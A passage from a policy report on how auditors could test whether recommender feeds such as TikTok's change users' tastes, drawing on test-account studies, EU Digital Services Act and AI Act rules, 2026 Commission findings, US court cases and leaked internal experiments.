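After about 100 videos, the account that liked pets had received three times as many pet videos as the control, and the one that liked sports had received twice as many sports videos. An account that liked sad videos on any topic got no clear increase in sad videos. One that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control by its 125th video, and three times as many by the end, even though it skipped the last 50.

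None of these results concerns taste, because the test accounts follow a fixed rule. They respond to the hundredth sad video as they did to the first, and they cannot form habits or learn what they enjoy. In the earlier equations for a feed that reacts to its user, a test account therefore helps to estimate r, the number of extra videos the feed shows after each one watched, but not h, the direct effect of past viewing on the user.

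An auditor could still use r to correct an estimate from real users' records. In the earlier example, h was 0.1, b (the extra viewing caused by each extra video shown) was 0.3 and r was 1.5, so the naive estimate of habit was 0.55. Subtracting b × r, or 0.45, recovers the true 0.1. But the feed may react more strongly to likes from a new account, which has no history, than to likes from a long-standing user. If r were only 1.0 for real users, the naive estimate would be 0.4. Subtracting 0.45 would give −0.05, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that watching celebrity videos puts people off them.

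The study also used only one account for each target, so the researchers could not tell how much two identical accounts would differ by chance. The control account, unlike the others, never liked anything. An account that liked the same number of videos at random would be a better control.

The researchers used the same classifier to choose which videos to like and to count the results. If it mislabelled songs about break-ups as mental health videos, the account would like them, TikTok might recommend more, and the classifier would count those as successes. In a manual check of 126 videos, it labelled 81% correctly but wrongly flagged 26% of the videos that were not about mental health. Suppose 10 of the control account's 200 videos were about mental health. At the error rates found in the check, the classifier would flag about 9 of them and 49 others. The true error rate was probably lower,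 because many of the videos in the check came from related subjects and the researchers used a stricter threshold for the mental health account. The classifier also performed poorly on eating disorders and self-harm, two subjects of particular interest to regulators.

### What EU law makes available

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles matter most here.

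| Article | Duty | Use in a test of taste change |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including those that arise from the recommender's design | Shows which effects the platform measured |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks | Gives the platform a reason to test changes to its feed |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Gives an auditor access to internal data, but to check compliance with the Act |
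| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Supplies an alternative feed for an experiment |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify | Can supply exposure records and past test results |

The risks in Article 34 include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. A change in taste is not on the list, so it matters under the Act only if it contributes to a listed risk.

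Users who choose the feed without profiling make a poor baseline, because they may be few and may differ from everyone else. Low take-up is common for optional settings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) reports, citing internal data released in litigation, that fewer than 2% of young users adopted some of Meta's safety tools. An auditor could instead invite randomly chosen users to switch.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. One covers public information, such as posts and view counts. The other, open since 29 October 2025, lets researchers vetted by a national regulator apply for internal data. The Commission's rules for this route mention individual histories of exposure and engagement, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. Such records could support the consumption claim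 and sometimes part of the taste claim. However, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request for data the platform doesn't have, and Article 40 does not require it to run a new experiment.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data. Even full access to public data would not show which posts any one person saw.

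### The Commission's findings in 2026

In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act. It was concerned that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July, the Commission criticised infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram, and found that Meta had not adequately reduced the risks to users' mental health (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

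Both cases concern compulsive use. The Commission needs evidence that the designs put people at risk of using the apps too much, which is close to the consumption claim, and that the companies' safeguards are inadequate. It doesn't need evidence for the taste claim, since people can use an app compulsively without their tastes changing.

The 6 November finding concerns TikTok's recommender itself. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission warns that endless repetition can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists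 and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

This case rests on repeated exposure and on inadequate assessment and mitigation of the risk. Hundreds of sad videos could harm a teenager without making her more likely to pick one from a mixed selection. An official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for a case about exposure, but an auditor testing the selection claim would need to know how TikTok trained the system. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the evidence.

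According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's 2025 risk assessment acknowledges that repeatedly viewing permitted videos can affect well-being, but gives little information about how often similar videos follow an initial viewing or whether they become more extreme. It rates this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which it puts at medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules. Isola is right that these removals cannot show whether TikTok's system for spacing out similar permitted videos works. A better test would switch that system on and off at random and compare the length of runs of similar videos in users' feeds.

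The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This could stop the feed from treating a pause on a sad video as a request for more. But it might not remove the incentive to change users' tastes, because a system that scores well when users ask for celebrity videos could still raise its score by making them want more of these videos.

Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture. The company can examine the evidence and respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the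 fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences. Martin also reports that the case inspired part of the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Another EU law, the AI Act, has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, but a recommender falls under the ban only if it meets all of the ban's conditions in Article 5.

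1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Because an "effect" is enough for the second condition, a regulator can establish it without proving the selection claim or the intent claim. Under the recitals, which explain the law's aims, nobody needs to have intended significant harm. But purpose may still matter when the technique is manipulative rather than subliminal, because of the word "purposefully". That word is hard to apply if a training process found the technique and no employee chose it.

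An experiment with a common test feed could provide evidence on the third condition by showing that people choose differently because of their feed, but it would not establish the other conditions. If twelve weeks of openly labelled celebrity videos raise a user's taste for them by 3 percentage points, the feed may have neither impaired her judgement nor harmed her. The auditor would also have to test whether users understood their options and could still act on goals they had stated beforehand. A recommender could breach the ban even without changing tastes, for instance by using a false claim to push someone into a ruinous purchase.

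### What American courts have established

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a case about harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta records that jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, knew or should reasonably have known that Instagram was dangerous for minors, and failed to warn users adequately. The verdict against YouTube was similar. None of these findings requires proof of purpose, because a firm can be negligent about a danger it never noticed.

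On a separate *Verdict Form* about damages, jurors found that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They answered a single question covering all three, so the form does not show which they found. In California, malice includes conduct intended to injure and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The jury therefore did not decide whether either company wanted to change what users would choose, or selected its recommender for that effect.

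CPR News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July. In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to MLex.

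Many other cases have ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Because the deal ended a federal trial that had barely begun, and Meta continues to deny wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026), the settlement does not establish the company's purpose.

The Meta settlement may improve auditors' access. In *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, Olaizola Rosenblat writes that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and engineers, and will report annually on whether the company keeps its promises. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta does not choose the auditor, but most of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding. Platformer reports that a new research foundation will also receive data from users who consent.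 The auditor could ask for experiments on users' tastes, but does not need them to check that Meta complies with the settlement.

### Experiments that outsiders did not see

Litigation and leaks have also revealed that TikTok ran some of the comparisons an auditor would want. In 2021, the company changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful content, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok wanted to know whether the change made the app less "sticky". The users kept on the old version included a 16-year-old boy whose feed contained many videos about sadness and suicide, and who later died by suicide. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), TikTok confirmed in a court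 filing that its tests may leave some users with the original experience, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

The test shows that TikTok cared about how the change affected engagement. Because 90% of users already had the change, the test doesn't show that TikTok would have withdrawn it if engagement had fallen. It also doesn't show any effect on taste, although TikTok could have measured one by giving both groups a common test feed.

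New York's lawsuit describes another experiment, on a tool called "Algo Refresh" that was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the allegation that thousands of users who turned it on in 2023 received a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who got the working version, measuring time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations and says it tests features to understand how they work in the real world.

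If the allegation is true, the design would separate the effect of a new feed from the effect of believing one had it. Comparing the two groups' responses to the same test feed some weeks later could have shown whether escaping an old feed changes taste. The result would apply only to people who wanted a reset, and they had not agreed to a placebo. An auditor could run a similar test with consenting adults who know they may not get a working reset at first.

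### Limits that remain with good access

Article 72 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission order a platform to keep documents needed to monitor compliance, but platforms decide what to log long before an audit, and an order cannot recover records they never made. An auditor who expects to test a future update should therefore ask for complete logs and a copy of the old model in advance.

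Some effects may also develop too slowly for an ordinary experiment to detect. Suppose a feed would eventually raise the share of people who pick celebrity videos by 6 points, with half of the remaining increase occurring each year. After twelve weeks, the share would have risen by only 0.9 points. If the share started at 13%, an experiment would need about 22,500 users per group, each making one test choice, to detect that change. A smaller study would probably miss it, and the firm could mistake the null result for evidence that the feed is harmless.

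Auditors may have no group left for comparison that the recommender hasn't influenced. Long-standing users have already been exposed to the feed, as they had in the experiments that switched algorithms off. New users bring tastes from other apps, and people who never join hear about the platform's videos from friends.

Comparing countries can help when a platform changes its feed in only one of them, but news, culture and rival apps also differ between countries. Auditors can do better when a regulator orders a change that engineers will introduce gradually anyway. If the engineers choose at random who gets it first, the auditor can fairly compare users with and without the change for some weeks, and nobody waits longer than necessary. The comparison ends when everyone has the change, so it cannot measure effects that take years.

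### What an audit report should disclose

- Which of the four claims the auditor tested, and the baseline, with the date on which the auditor chose them.
- Which data, experiments and documents the auditor requested, and which ones the platform refused or had never recorded.
- How people or test accounts entered the study, how many dropped out, and whether any were minors.
- Which versions of the recommender ran and when, including their objectives, horizons and the measures that staff used to choose between them.
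- What the test feed contained, or why the auditor could not use one.
- The estimated effect with its margin of error, and the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect.
- Which other explanations remain, such as learning, search costs or a change in follow lists.
- Who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the platform could change or delay the report.
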